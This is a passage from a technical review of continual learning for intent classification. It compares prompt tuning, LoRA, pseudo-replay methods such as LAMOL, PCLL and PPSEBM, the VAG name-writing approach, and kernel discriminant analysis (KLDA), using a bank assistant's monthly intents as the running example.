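| Prompt tuning, TACRED | 4.59 | −50.31 | 47.52 | 12.5 |
| LoRA, Banking | 14.90 | −86.06 | 87.54 | 14.3 |
| LoRA, CLINC | 12.02 | −88.95 | 90.90 | 6.7 |
| LoRA, TACRED | 16.00 | −76.54 | 80.75 | 12.5 |

LoRA learned each new task well and then forgot nearly all of it. Its final accuracy is only slightly above that of a model that classifies only the last task correctly. Freezing the original weights doesn't help, because every later task changes the same correction $AB$, and the model uses the sum of the frozen weights and $AB$.

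Kim and colleagues point out that prompt tuning has a smaller backward transfer only because it learned less in the first place. On Banking, the model gained only about 18 points on a new task and then lost all of them.

As with plain fine-tuning, the features degraded much less than the output. With nearest-class-mean classification on the features, prompt tuning's backward transfer was 1.06 points on Banking, −1.33 on CLINC and −6.66 on TACRED.

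These runs used plain prompt tuning, without L2P's pool and keys, so they don't test whether selecting prompts would help. It is also unclear from them why the prompts learned so little on Banking, though one possible reason is that prompts are hard to train. Razdaibiedina and colleagues cite earlier work in which optimizing prompt vectors directly was unstable, and they pass each prompt through a small extra network to stabilize training.

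### Why L2P does well on some images

L2P is known mainly for its results on images, which vary widely. *AnaCP* (Momeni, Xiao and Liu, 2025) compared prompt methods on five image datasets, each split into ten tasks, using DINO-v2, an image model pretrained without labels on a very large collection. DualPrompt adds a prompt shared by all tasks, and CODA-Prompt uses a weighted sum of components instead of selecting whole prompts.

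| Last accuracy (%) | CIFAR100 | ImageNet-R | CUB | TinyImageNet | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 84.16 | 79.57 | 72.45 | 84.45 | 40.83 |
| DualPrompt | 83.46 | 79.61 | 72.33 | 84.64 | 39.15 |
| CODA-Prompt | 86.83 | 82.39 | 73.08 | 85.50 | 42.63 |
| Linear classifier on frozen features, all classes at once | 89.29 | 82.49 | 89.33 | 85.43 | 86.84 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 93.35 | 88.79 | 89.87 | 88.81 | 89.92 |

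The frozen features do not explain the collapse on Cars, a dataset of 196 car models, because a linear classifier on the same features reached 86.84% when it saw all the classes together. L2P scored less than half of that when it learned the classes in sequence. Even assigning each image to the class with the nearest average features, without any training, gave 55.36%.

Thede and colleagues tested the usual explanation for L2P's good scores, that it retrieves the right prompt for each image. They found that the prompts it learns become nearly identical. On CIFAR100, the selected prompts had an average similarity of 96.93 out of 100. When they removed the query, so that every image received the same prompts, accuracy went from 85.02% to 86.47% on CIFAR100 and from 68.43% to 69.36% on ImageNet-R. Both changes are within the variation between runs, so selecting prompts for each image had no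 measurable benefit.

Wang and colleagues did lose almost 30 points when they replaced the pool with a single prompt, but that was on the sequence of five very different datasets, where each task tended to select its own prompts. On CIFAR-100, they too found that the tasks largely shared all the prompts. Selection therefore seems to matter when tasks are very different. The bank's tasks are all short customer messages, so they are more like the CIFAR case.

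Thede and colleagues attribute the good scores to the small number of trainable parameters. On images, their baseline with one set of prompts and no selection matched or beat the more elaborate methods. Versions with more trainable parameters learned more from each task but also forgot more, and the sizes that prompt methods typically use happened to balance learning and forgetting well. Adding EWC, a weight penalty, improved the baseline further and made its accuracy less sensitive to size.

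The reason for the failure on Cars is less certain. Cars and CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, contain many classes that look alike, and all three prompt methods fall furthest behind the linear classifier on these two datasets. The missing comparisons between tasks would reduce accuracy more when similar classes are in different tasks. That fits the scores, but neither study varied class similarity while keeping everything else fixed. If this explanation is right, Banking, which has many overlapping intents, should also be hard for prompts.

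Pretraining also matters, though it is hard to say how much. Momeni and colleagues warn that if an image model was pretrained with labels, its training data may have included some of the test classes, which would inflate its scores. L2P reached 84.16% on CIFAR100 with DINO-v2, which was pretrained without labels, so leaked labels can't explain that score. Momeni and colleagues also used MoCo-v3, which was pretrained without labels on a much smaller collection of images, but they left the prompt methods out of that comparison because their accuracy was much lower.

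L2P also does poorly on the four text benchmarks. The explanations are still guesses, since Thede and colleagues experimented only on images. Prompts of the size that suits image tasks may be too small for text, as their weak learning on Banking suggests. Prompt selection may also be unreliable. Zheng and colleagues found that the features of different texts lie within a narrow cone, so all the queries would be close together, and a small shift in a key could change which prompt a message gets.

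### Prompts for each class

Two recent methods give every class its own prompt, so learning one class doesn't overwrite another's prompt. *Rehearsal-free and Task-free Online Continual Learning With Contrastive Prompt* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also replaces the trained head with a nearest-class-mean classifier, which removes the head's bias toward recent classes. But the method still uses keys to choose a prompt at test time, so a *card lost* message could get the prompt for *link to existing card* before the classifier compares the message with the class averages. The experiments use two image datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, and no text.

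*Information-Theoretic Decoupled Prompt Tuning for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also avoids having to choose a prompt. It builds on CLIP, which encodes images and text as vectors that can be compared directly. For each class, CLIP's text encoder receives a prompt shared by all tasks, a prompt for that class, and the class name. The predicted class is the one whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector. Every class prompt is used in every prediction, so the method never has to guess which one applies. The shared prompt still changes with each task, and the method uses distillation to limit the resulting bias toward new classes. All the experiments classified images rather than text. An assistant could in principle compare a customer's message with encoded intent names in the same way, but it would lack CLIP's training on matched images and captions, which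 makes the two kinds of vector comparable.

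## Can a model rehearse with training texts it writes itself?

A few old texts per intent helped greatly in Paul and colleagues' test, but the bank has deleted its old messages. Its assistant runs on a language model, which can write text as well as classify it. After January's training, the model could write messages about lost cards and rehearse them in February. This method, called pseudo-replay, stores no real examples. Unlike weight penalties and learned prompts, it puts old and new classes in the same round of training.

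### One model as classifier and generator

The best-known version for text is *LAMOL* (Sun, Ho and Lee, 2019), which uses a single model, the smallest GPT-2, both to solve the tasks and to write the rehearsal texts. Every training example has a context, a question and an answer, with a special marker between the question and the answer. In the bank example, the context is the customer's message, the question might be "What is the intent?", and the answer is "card lost".

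The model learns from each example in two ways. As a classifier, it reads the message and the question and learns to write the answer. As a generator, it reads only a start marker and learns to write the whole example, including the message. For a message $x$, question $q$, answer $y$ and start marker $m$, the loss is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x, q) \;-\; \lambda \log p(x, q, y \mid m),$$

with $\lambda = 0.25$ in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

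Before February's training, the model writes a set of examples, beginning each from the start marker. It draws each word at random from the 20 most probable ones, so the examples vary. The system discards any example that does not contain exactly one answer marker, which happens less than 1% of the time. It then mixes the rest with February's real messages and trains the model on both with the same two-part loss. This also trains the model to generate January's texts, which it will need to do again in March.

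The generator's loss rewards the model for reproducing January's messages word for word. A synthetic message could therefore contain a real customer's name, and LAMOL has no check against that.

### How many synthetic texts each month gets

LAMOL writes $\gamma$ times as many synthetic texts as there are new real ones. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and 1,000 new messages each month, the model writes 200 texts about January's intents before training on February's messages.

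If all months share one start marker, January soon disappears. January's texts make up 200 of the 1,200 texts in February's training. If the model reproduces that mixture in March, only about 33 of its 200 synthetic texts concern January, and in April only about six. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues also tried a separate start marker for each task, called a task token. *RVAE-LAMOL* (2022), which describes a later variant, gives the number of texts for each earlier task as

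$$\frac{\gamma}{t-1}\,|D_t|,$$

where $|D_t|$ is the size of the new training set. (The original paper prints $\gamma - 1$ in the denominator, evidently a misprint.) In April, each of the three earlier months then gets about 67 texts.

Even when synthetic texts are split equally among earlier tasks, each task may get very few. The last of CLINC's 15 tasks has 1,000 real texts, so the model writes 200 synthetic ones for the 14 earlier tasks. That is about 14 per task, or 1.4 per old intent, compared with 100 real texts for each new intent. If a task's ten intents are equally likely, any given intent has a 23% chance of being absent from the task's 14 texts. Matching the 100 real texts per intent would take 14,000 synthetic ones.

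### One round with a wrong label

Suppose January's intents are *card lost* and *failed top-up*. Before February's training, the model writes these examples, among others.

| Synthetic message | Synthetic label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| I can't find my card anywhere | card lost | card lost |
| My top-up didn't go through | failed top-up | failed top-up |
| I lost money when my top-up failed | card lost | failed top-up |

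February's training treats the third label as correct, so it raises the score of *card lost* on messages about top-ups. No real January messages are available to lower it again. In March, the updated model writes January's texts again and is more likely to repeat the mistake.

As a rough worst case, suppose that 5% of the correct synthetic examples become wrong in each round and none become correct again. The first of CLINC's 15 tasks goes through 14 rounds, after which 49% of its examples would still be correct. In practice, errors should grow more slowly, because the weights still hold some of what the model learned from the real messages.

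Sun and colleagues found another kind of error in their own samples. The model sometimes wrote text for a different task than the marker indicated, such as a movie review after the marker for questions about Wikipedia articles. They concluded that a single marker is sometimes too weak to control the model.

LAMOL nevertheless worked well in the paper's experiments. Averaged over all six orders of three language tasks, plain fine-tuning scored 39.3, LAMOL with 20% synthetic texts and task tokens scored 79.5, and joint training scored 81.5. With 5% synthetic texts, adding task tokens raised LAMOL's score from 74.9 to 76.0. On a sequence of five tasks, rehearsing with 5% of the real texts worked about as well (74.5) as rehearsing with 20% synthetic texts (74.3). When the task order was reversed, the synthetic texts did better, scoring 76.9 against 75.9.

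All these tasks are easy to tell apart because the question reveals the task. One asks whether a movie review is positive, and another asks for details of a restaurant booking. When Shao and colleagues removed this cue by using the same question throughout, LAMOL reached only 42.56% on CLINC.

### Better synthetic texts

PCLL, from Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Conditioned VAE*, replaces the marker with an ordinary phrase that names the task, such as "For an utterance from the BANKING task". It also gives the generator an additional source of variety, a vector $z$ of 128 random numbers. For a message $x$ from task $t$, training maximises

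$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x,t)}\big[\log p(x \mid z, t)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x,t)\,\|\,p(z \mid t)\big).$$

Here $q(z \mid x,t)$ is a small network that maps the message to a distribution over $z$, and the first term trains the language model to reconstruct the message from a $z$ drawn from that distribution. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, measures how far this distribution is from $p(z \mid t)$, which depends only on the task's name. Keeping the two close lets the model generate new messages later without any real ones. It draws $z$ from $p(z \mid t)$, writes a message from it, and labels that message as it would a customer's.

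PCLL also softens wrong labels by distilling from the previous model on the synthetic texts. If the previous model gives the message about lost money a probability of 0.55 for *card lost* and 0.45 for *failed top-up*, the new model learns to match those probabilities as well as the label.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on eight intent datasets in sequence, including all of CLINC, Banking and HWU, with GPT-2 as the backbone. The scores are averages over six task orders, and both generative methods used 20% synthetic texts.

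| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 14.09 |
| LAMOL with task tokens | 51.81 |
| Replay of 1% real texts | 78.19 |
| PCLL | 90.25 |
| PCLL without the random vector | 86.09 |
| PCLL without distillation | 81.63 |
| PCLL without the task's name | 72.37 |
| Joint training | 96.25 |

LAMOL lost far more here than in its own paper, possibly because its synthetic texts have to represent all 334 intents in the eight datasets. PCLL's synthetic texts were also more varied, with 66% of their two-word sequences distinct, compared with 47% in LAMOL's and 80% in the real texts. Some of LAMOL's examples for Banking were plainly wrong, such as "I bought a used car" with the label *card linking*.

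PCLL's 90.25% comes from a test in which each dataset counts as one task and a phrase before every message names the dataset. The model never has to work out whether a message comes from Banking or CLINC, so this is not a class-incremental score. Removing the name lowered the score by 18 points, but it hurt both the generated texts and the predictions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. In Kim and colleagues' class-incremental tests, PCLL scored less than half of 90.25%.

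### The generator forgets too

A generator that learns tasks one after another can itself forget, as Momeni and Liu point out. Zhao and colleagues measured one symptom, a loss of variety in the generated texts. They had PCLL write CLINC texts at three points in a sequence of tasks that began with CLINC. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct fell from 80% right after CLINC to 73% after four tasks and 69% after eight. They attribute some of the remaining forgetting to this loss.

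They also found that PCLL generated hardly any texts for rare classes. In a dataset of flight queries, for example, the intent *meal* has about six training texts (0.13% of the total) and almost never appeared in rehearsal.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes forgetting, which comes from interference between tasks, from model collapse, in which a generative model degrades because it trains on its own output. Pseudo-replay is meant to limit forgetting but risks model collapse.

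Filtering the synthetic texts could remove some errors. In *Dual-LoRA and Quality-Enhanced Pseudo Replay for Multimodal Continual Food Learning* (2025), a model lists the ingredients in the same food photograph several times, and a majority vote decides which ones to keep for rehearsal. The bank's model could label each synthetic message several times too, but a vote can't catch a mistake that the model makes consistently. *How DDAIR you?* (2026) uses a separate sentence encoder to find ambiguous synthetic messages by comparing them with real examples of each intent. It studies intent recognition with little data but not a sequence of tasks, and it needs two to five real examples per intent, which the replay-free rule forbids keeping.

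Generating more synthetic text also helps, up to a point. PCLL's accuracy was 73.61% with a ratio of 0.01, 90.25% with 0.2 and 91.31% with 1.0, so the last increase gained about one point from five times as much generated text. Momeni and Liu consider generation too slow for pseudo-replay to match joint training in practice.

### A separate, smaller generator

PPSEBM, from Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PPSEBM*, gives the job of writing old texts to a second network with 28 million weights, while the main model is Mistral 7B. The generator is an energy-based model. It starts from a simple bell-shaped distribution $p_0(z)$ over a vector $z$ and reshapes it:

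$$p(z) \propto \exp\big(f(z)\big)\,p_0(z).$$

The function $f$, a small network, learns to give high values to vectors that correspond to realistic training texts. The energy is the negative of $f$, so realistic texts have low energy. To write a text, the system draws a random vector, moves it toward higher probability in about 20 small, slightly random steps, and feeds the result to a decoder that produces words one at a time.

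After each task, PPSEBM's generator writes texts for that task, and the system saves them for all later rounds. This avoids the repeated regeneration that makes LAMOL's errors build up, but the file of synthetic texts keeps growing. PPSEBM also adds a few trainable input vectors for each task and freezes them afterward, much as Progressive Prompts does, but it continues to train the main model's weights.

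Li and colleagues reran the earlier methods with Mistral 7B on the three tasks from the LAMOL experiments. The table gives averages over the six task orders. *LSEBMCL* (2025) introduced an earlier system that had an energy-based generator but not the extra vectors.

| Method | 5% synthetic texts | 20% synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|
| LAMOL | 75.9 | 80.7 |
| LSEBMCL | 82.4 | 82.9 |
| PPSEBM | 83.0 | 83.4 |

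Plain fine-tuning scored 40.8 and joint training 87.0. PPSEBM scored 3.6 points below joint training on average. Li and colleagues say it comes within 1.5%, but that is true only of its best task order. The generator alone produced most of the gain. In one task order, the system scored 48.2 with neither part, 78.7 with only the extra vectors, 82.4 with only the generator and 83.4 with both.

Training the generator took 17 minutes, compared with about 19 hours for the main model, and writing 5% synthetic texts took less than a minute. So a generator can add little training time, at least when the main model is large. However, these results are for task-incremental learning, and they do not show whether the saved texts would help a model distinguish 150 intents from different months. Chen and colleagues also describe a method in which a large model writes and refines its own rehearsal examples.

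### Writing the name of the class

VAG, Shao and colleagues' system, changes the output as well as the training data. It has BART-base write the intent's name, such as "card lost", using the output layer from pretraining, instead of adding a row of untrained weights for each new intent. The generated name may not match exactly, so a separate sentence encoder picks the most similar intent name seen so far. If the model writes "card missing", the assistant can still answer "card lost".

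Shao and colleagues first tested this change alone, with plain fine-tuning and no protection against forgetting. The table shows these results and those for the complete system.

| Final accuracy (%) | CLINC | Banking | 20News | FewRel | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One row per class, plain fine-tuning | 7.37 | 14.43 | 9.96 | 12.39 | 10.96 |
| Writing the name, plain fine-tuning | 37.63 | 26.88 | 44.17 | 19.44 | 23.44 |
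| VAG | 65.69 | 55.19 | 73.51 | 52.26 | 46.15 |
| Joint training | 94.66 | 88.61 | 86.81 | 85.14 | 70.38 |

20News is a set of newsgroup posts sorted by topic. The change of output also helped other methods, raising L2P from 3.32% to 43.84% on CLINC and EWC from 7.67% to 44.23%.

The generative models in Zheng and colleagues' study also wrote out intent names, yet they forgot nearly everything on the same split of CLINC. These models have only a decoder, while BART has an encoder and a decoder. Shao and colleagues' similarity search accepts names that are close but not exact. No experiment shows which of these differences matters.

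### What happens to the features

Shao and colleagues explain the gain by what happens to the backbone. They measure how tightly each class's features cluster with

$$\mathcal{NC} = \frac{1}{K}\operatorname{trace}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes the spread of features within classes, $\Sigma_B$ describes the spread of the class averages, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which stands in for division. Suppose there is a single feature and two classes with averages at −1 and 1, so the spread of the averages is 1. If the variance within each class is 0.5, the value is 0.25. If training shrinks that variance to 0.05, the value falls to 0.025.

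Tight clusters help separate the classes a model is learning. But a model that keeps only the current intent of each message discards details it may need to recognize intents added later. Shao and colleagues therefore treat a high value as a sign that the model can still learn new classes.

| $\mathcal{NC}$ | CLINC | Banking | 20News | FewRel | TACRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.84 | 109.55 | 15.92 | 321.09 | 46.79 |
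| One row per class | 8.70 | 46.34 | 2.16 | 77.31 | 32.78 |
| Writing the name | 53.47 | 72.34 | 13.95 | 170.25 | 40.54 |
| VAG | 57.24 | 71.04 | 15.51 | 190.09 | 45.54 |

On every dataset, writing the class name kept the features much closer to their original state than training one row per class did. This doesn't show that the features caused the higher accuracy. The value is highest before any training, when the model can't yet classify anything, so a high value alone isn't useful. On Banking, VAG has a slightly lower value than plain name-writing but twice the accuracy, so the rest of VAG must help in some other way.

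### Limiting the competition between words

BART's vocabulary has 50,265 entries, and the ordinary loss lowers the scores of all the words that are not in the correct name. During February's training, that includes "lost". VAG computes the softmax only over $V_t$, the set of words that occur in the current task's names:

$$P'(w \mid x) = \frac{\exp(E_w^\top d)}{\sum_{v \in V_t}\exp(E_v^\top d)},$$

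where $E_w$ is the output vector of word $w$ and $d$ is the decoder's output at that position. If February's intents are *transfer delayed* and *transfer cancelled*, the set contains "transfer", "delayed" and "cancelled". The loss no longer pushes down "lost" or "card". When a February intent such as *card arrival* also contains "card", training can still lower its score on messages about transfers.

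Like freezing old rows in the head, this protects old output weights from new data but doesn't train the model to compare labels from different tasks. Suppose a message is about a delayed transfer, and the model's scores for the first word of the answer are 1.5 for "transfer", −3 for each of February's other two words, and 2 for "card", which is outside February's set. Within that set, "transfer" has a probability of 0.98, so the loss is almost zero. At test time, the month is unknown, so all words compete and the answer starts with "card".

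### Rehearsing the names of old classes

For pseudo-replay, VAG makes training texts for old classes by adding a related word or so to each class name, so it needs no generator of customer messages. In Shao and colleagues' examples, "improve credit score" becomes "improve credit rating score", and "change language" becomes "change translation language". A standard text-augmentation tool chooses the added words. The bank would only have to keep its list of intent names, which contains nothing from its customers' messages.

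Training uses one synthetic text for every ten real ones, so the last CLINC task has 100 synthetic texts for 140 old intents. Using more made little difference.

Shao and colleagues intended these texts to help build boundaries between old and new classes, but the loss compares each synthetic text only with the words of its own task. An example for *card lost* trains the model to choose "card" over "failed", but never over "transfer". Rehearsal can refresh the old intents, but any boundary between them and the new ones has to form indirectly, through the shared weights.

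The ablation fits this reading. Together, the restricted loss and the rehearsal raised accuracy on CLINC from 37.63% to 65.69%, and on FewRel from 19.44% to 52.26%. Shao and colleagues also removed each part separately and plotted the results. Each part helped on its own, but rehearsal added little when the model already had the restricted loss. Without the restricted loss, the model strongly favoured the most recent classes.

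Real texts are more useful for rehearsal than altered class names. Storing 1% of the old training data, about one text per CLINC intent, raised VAG's accuracy from 65.69% to 72.44%, and storing 5% raised it to 85.00%. Plain replay with 5% of the data, without any part of VAG, reached 85.31%.

### When the name says little

VAG depends on descriptive class names. CLINC and Banking have readable names, but Shao and colleagues had to rewrite those in 20News, changing "comp.sys.ibm.pc.hardware" to "computer system ibm pc hardware", for example. If the bank's systems label an intent with an internal code, altering the code won't produce anything like a customer's message, and the pretrained model won't have learned what the code means.

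Shao and colleagues list this as a limitation but do not measure its effect. On images, *LVP CLIP* (2025) reports that methods which match a picture to a class name are sensitive to the wording and less effective for classes without meaningful names. It instead compares new images with training images. A bank that must delete its messages couldn't use this method directly.

Better descriptions are another option. Shao and colleagues suggest naming a class by summarising its training texts. Similarly, in *Few-Shot, No Problem* (2025), a large language model writes a detailed description of each relation between entities, and training pulls each example's features toward the description of its own relation and away from the others. The bank could write such descriptions before it deletes the messages and keep them afterwards. Descriptions of closely related intents would need especially careful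 wording, since a description of *card lost* that mentions only a missing card would also fit many messages about *link to existing card*.

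## How do stored class statistics on a frozen model replace training?

Instead of written descriptions, the bank could store only the average features for each intent, which it would compute by running January's messages through the frozen backbone before deleting them. It would then assign each new message to the intent with the closest average. The classifier becomes much more accurate if the bank also records how widely features spread around the averages. Computing the averages and the spread doesn't require gradient descent.

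### Nearest class mean

The nearest-class-mean classifier stores one vector for each class $c$,

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i),$$

where $n_c$ is the number of training texts in the class. The texts can arrive one at a time, because each new one moves the mean by a simple rule,

$$\mu_c \leftarrow \mu_c + \frac{h(x)-\mu_c}{n_c},$$

with $n_c$ now including the new text. If nine messages average 2.0 in some feature and the tenth has 3.0, the mean moves to 2.1. To classify a message, Momeni and colleagues pick the class whose mean makes the smallest angle with the message's features. Other versions use straight-line distance.

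February's messages affect only the means of February's intents, so the mean of *card lost* does not change. Because the backbone is frozen, a lost-card message has the same features in March as in January, and its similarity to *card lost* stays the same. The classifier may still assign the message to a new intent that lies closer to it, as can happen whenever classes are added. But the order in which classes arrive makes no difference. Momeni and colleagues reshuffled the classes for each run, and this classifier's accuracy did not vary.

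The method also classifies all four points correctly in the example from Lesort and colleagues, where two separately trained heads got every point wrong. Each class in that example has only one point, so each point is its own class's mean, and the nearest mean is always the right one.

Real classes are harder to separate by their means alone. *RanPAC* (McDonnell, Gong et al., 2023) examined the class means that a pretrained image model produces for 200 classes. The means were strongly correlated, so an image was often about equally similar to several of them. Correcting for correlations between features raised accuracy on the training images from 64% to 75%.

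### Allowing for the spread

Suppose the backbone produces only two features. The first tracks message length, which varies a lot within every intent. The second responds to words about adding money and varies little within an intent. Their variances are 16 and 0.25, so their standard deviations are 4 and 0.5. A customer's long message about a lost card has features (5, 1.2).

| | *card lost* | *failed top-up* |
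|---|---|---|
| Class mean | (1, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Squared distance from the message | 16 + 0.04 = 16.04 | 0 + 3.24 = 3.24 |
| Each part divided by its variance | 1 + 0.16 = 1.16 | 0 + 12.96 = 12.96 |

The message is closest to the *failed top-up* mean by plain distance, but only because it is long. Dividing by the variances reverses the result, because the message is only one standard deviation longer than a typical lost-card message but 3.6 standard deviations away from *failed top-up* on the feature that matters.

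Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) derives this correction from a probability model. It assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around the class mean, and that all classes have the same covariance matrix,

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(h(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(h(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top ,$$

where $N$ is the total number of texts. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries show how pairs of features vary together. If class $c$ makes up a share $\pi_c$ of all messages, Bayes' rule gives

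$$\log P(c \mid h) = -\tfrac12 (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) + \log \pi_c + \text{constant}.$$

The product in the first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which equals 1.16 and 12.96 in the example. Multiplying it out gives a term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ that is the same for every class, so it can't affect the choice. The rest is a linear score with

$$w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac12\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\pi_c .$$

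The result is an ordinary head with one row of weights and one constant per class, but the numbers come from a formula instead of training. In the example, *card lost* has the row (0.0625, 4) and the constant −2.03, and *failed top-up* has (0.3125, 12) and −18.78. These constants omit the $\log \pi_c$ terms, which are equal for both classes. The message scores 3.08 for *card lost* and −2.82 for *failed top-up*, so the model gives *card lost* a probability of 99.7%.

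Bing, Li and Wegkamp (2024), in *A New Regression Lens on Multi-Class Classification*, note that this rule is the best possible classifier if the Gaussian assumption holds. Momeni and colleagues leave out $\log\pi_c$, which amounts to assuming that all intents are equally common. With that term included, an intent four times as common as another would start $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ points ahead. Leaving it out suits CLINC better than HWU, whose intents differ widely in size.

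### One covariance for all months

The bank can update the shared covariance without the old messages. Each message's deviation is measured from its own class mean, so February's messages only add their own deviations to the total. If January and February each have 1,000 messages, with variances of 0.25 and 0.35 in some feature, the shared variance is 0.30.

Unlike the means, this matrix changes January's rows every month, because each row is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. In the example, suppose February brings as many messages as January, but with a much larger variance of 7.75 in the second feature. The shared variance rises from 0.25 to 4. The long message about the lost card is then at a squared distance of 1.01 from *card lost* and 0.81 from *failed top-up*, so the assistant wrongly chooses *failed top-up*, although it chose correctly between the same two intents in January.

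The error comes from using one covariance matrix for classes with different spreads. It is not forgetting in the usual sense, because computing the matrix from both months at once would give the same values and the same mistake.

### A kernel for classes that straight boundaries can't separate

LDA can only draw straight boundaries between classes. Suppose there is one feature, and customers report a lost card in two different ways, which puts their messages near −2 and 2. Messages about failed top-ups lie near 0. Both class means are 0, so neither nearest-mean classification nor LDA can separate the two intents.

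Kernel linear discriminant analysis (KLDA), the method Momeni and colleagues propose, addresses this by comparing texts with the radial basis function kernel,

$$K(h,h') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h-h'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The kernel is 1 for identical features and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 1$, the similarity is 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.14 at distance 2. A lost-card message at 1.8 has an average similarity of 0.49 to the examples at −2 and 2, and 0.20 to the top-up example at 0, so the intents are now separable.

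A standard kernel method needs a matrix of similarities between every pair of training texts. For CLINC's 10,000 training texts, that matrix has 100 million entries, and it grows with the square of the number of texts. Momeni and colleagues rule it out as too large. The ban on old data is an even stronger reason to rule it out, because comparing February's texts with January's requires keeping the features of each January text.

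KLDA instead replaces each feature vector with a longer vector $z(h)$ whose ordinary dot products approximate the kernel:

$$z(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\big[\cos(\omega_1^\top h+\beta_1),\;\dots,\;\cos(\omega_D^\top h+\beta_D)\big].$$

Each $\omega_j$ is a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution with variance $1/\sigma^2$, and each $\beta_j$ is a random angle between 0 and $2\pi$. These values are called random Fourier features. A standard identity explains why they work:

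$$2\cos(\omega^\top h+\beta)\cos(\omega^\top h'+\beta) = \cos\!\big(\omega^\top(h-h')\big) + \cos\!\big(\omega^\top(h+h')+2\beta\big).$$

The second term averages to zero over random angles $\beta$, and the first term averages to exactly $K(h,h')$ over random $\omega$. The dot product $z(h)^\top z(h')$ is the mean of $D$ such terms, so it approaches the kernel as $D$ grows. With $D = 5{,}000$, the value Momeni and colleagues chose, the estimate for two unrelated texts is typically off by about 0.014.

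The new vectors also solve the storage problem, because one stored mean per class can replace that class's training texts. The dot product of $z(h)$ with the mean of a class's $z$ vectors approximates the average similarity between the message and all of that class's training texts.

### The training algorithm

KLDA applies LDA to these longer vectors. Training goes through the following steps.

1. Draw the random vectors $\omega_j$ and angles $\beta_j$ once and keep them for good.
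2. Set the shared covariance $\Sigma$, a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000, and the total text count $N$ to zero.
3. When a class $m$ arrives, run its $n_m$ training texts through the frozen backbone and convert each feature vector to $z_i$.
4. Save the old count as $N_{\text{prev}}$ and add $n_m$ to $N$.
5. Store the class mean $\mu_m$ of the vectors $z_i$.
6. Update the shared covariance:

$$\Sigma \leftarrow \frac{N_{\text{prev}}}{N}\,\Sigma + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n_m}(z_i-\mu_m)(z_i-\mu_m)^\top .$$

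To classify a text, the system computes $w_m = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_m$ and $b_m = -\frac12\mu_m^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_m$ for every class $m$ and picks the class with the highest score $z(h)^\top w_m + b_m$. Training has no other steps, and each text goes through the backbone only once.

The formula for $w_m$ requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which may not exist during the early tasks. A covariance computed from $N$ texts in $M$ classes has at most $N-M$ independent directions. After the first CLINC task, with about 1,000 texts in 15 classes, that is about 985 of the 5,000 needed, and there are not enough until the sixth of the ten tasks. The published formulas don't correct for this, so an implementation needs an extra term, such as a small number added to the diagonal. The problem matters less for the reported scores, which Momeni and colleagues measured after the last task.

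The algorithm also requires all of a class's texts at once. If the bank collects more lost-card messages in March, running the update again would replace the January mean instead of refining it.

Because the features depend on random draws, Momeni and colleagues also built an ensemble, KLDA-E. It consists of five KLDA models with different random vectors and angles on the same backbone. Each model turns its scores into probabilities, and the ensemble picks the class with the highest average,

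$$\hat y = \arg\max_m \frac15\sum_{e=1}^{5}P_e(y=m\mid x).$$

Suppose only two intents are plausible, and the five models give *card lost* probabilities of 0.45, 0.62, 0.58, 0.40 and 0.65. The average is 0.54, so the ensemble predicts *card lost* even though two models give the other intent a higher probability. Averaging helped on text, but Momeni and colleagues saw no notable improvement on images.

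### The published kernel widths can't be right as written

Momeni and colleagues report choosing $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.000001, depending on the backbone. In the paper's kernel formula, values this small would make nearly all texts look unrelated. *KLDA*, Momeni's guide to the released code, lists the setting for each backbone and calls it the kernel's bandwidth, or width.

| Backbone | Published value | Similarity at distance 1, by the paper's formula | Width if the value is an inverse |
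|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3b | 0.05 | $e^{-200}$ | 3.2 |
| MiniLM | 0.01 | $e^{-5{,}000}$ | 7.1 |
| BERT-base, RoBERTa-large | 0.005 | $e^{-20{,}000}$ | 10 |
| BART-base | 0.0001 | $e^{-50{,}000{,}000}$ | 71 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.000005 | $e^{-20{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ | 316 |

Taken literally, the BART setting gives two texts only 0.001 apart a similarity of about $10^{-22}$. The new features of each text would then behave like independent random numbers, and class means would not help classify unseen messages. Accuracy on CLINC would be near one in 150, but KLDA reached 95.90%. The formula could work only if BART placed similar texts about 0.0001 apart.

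The code most likely uses the number as an inverse width. *Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis (KFDA)*, the manual of an R package, for example, describes its parameter sigma as the inverse kernel width. If the KLDA code computes $\exp(-s\lVert h-h'\rVert^2)$ with the published value as $s$, the widths are those in the last column, which are plausible for vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries.

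That is an inference from the numbers, and the guide doesn't explain how the value enters the calculation. The published settings also have smaller inconsistencies. The T5-3b value lies outside the paper's stated range, and the paper's test of different $D$ values used 0.001 with BART, ten times the value in the guide. Anyone implementing KLDA from the paper alone should test widths on their own features.

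### What happens to the two causes of forgetting

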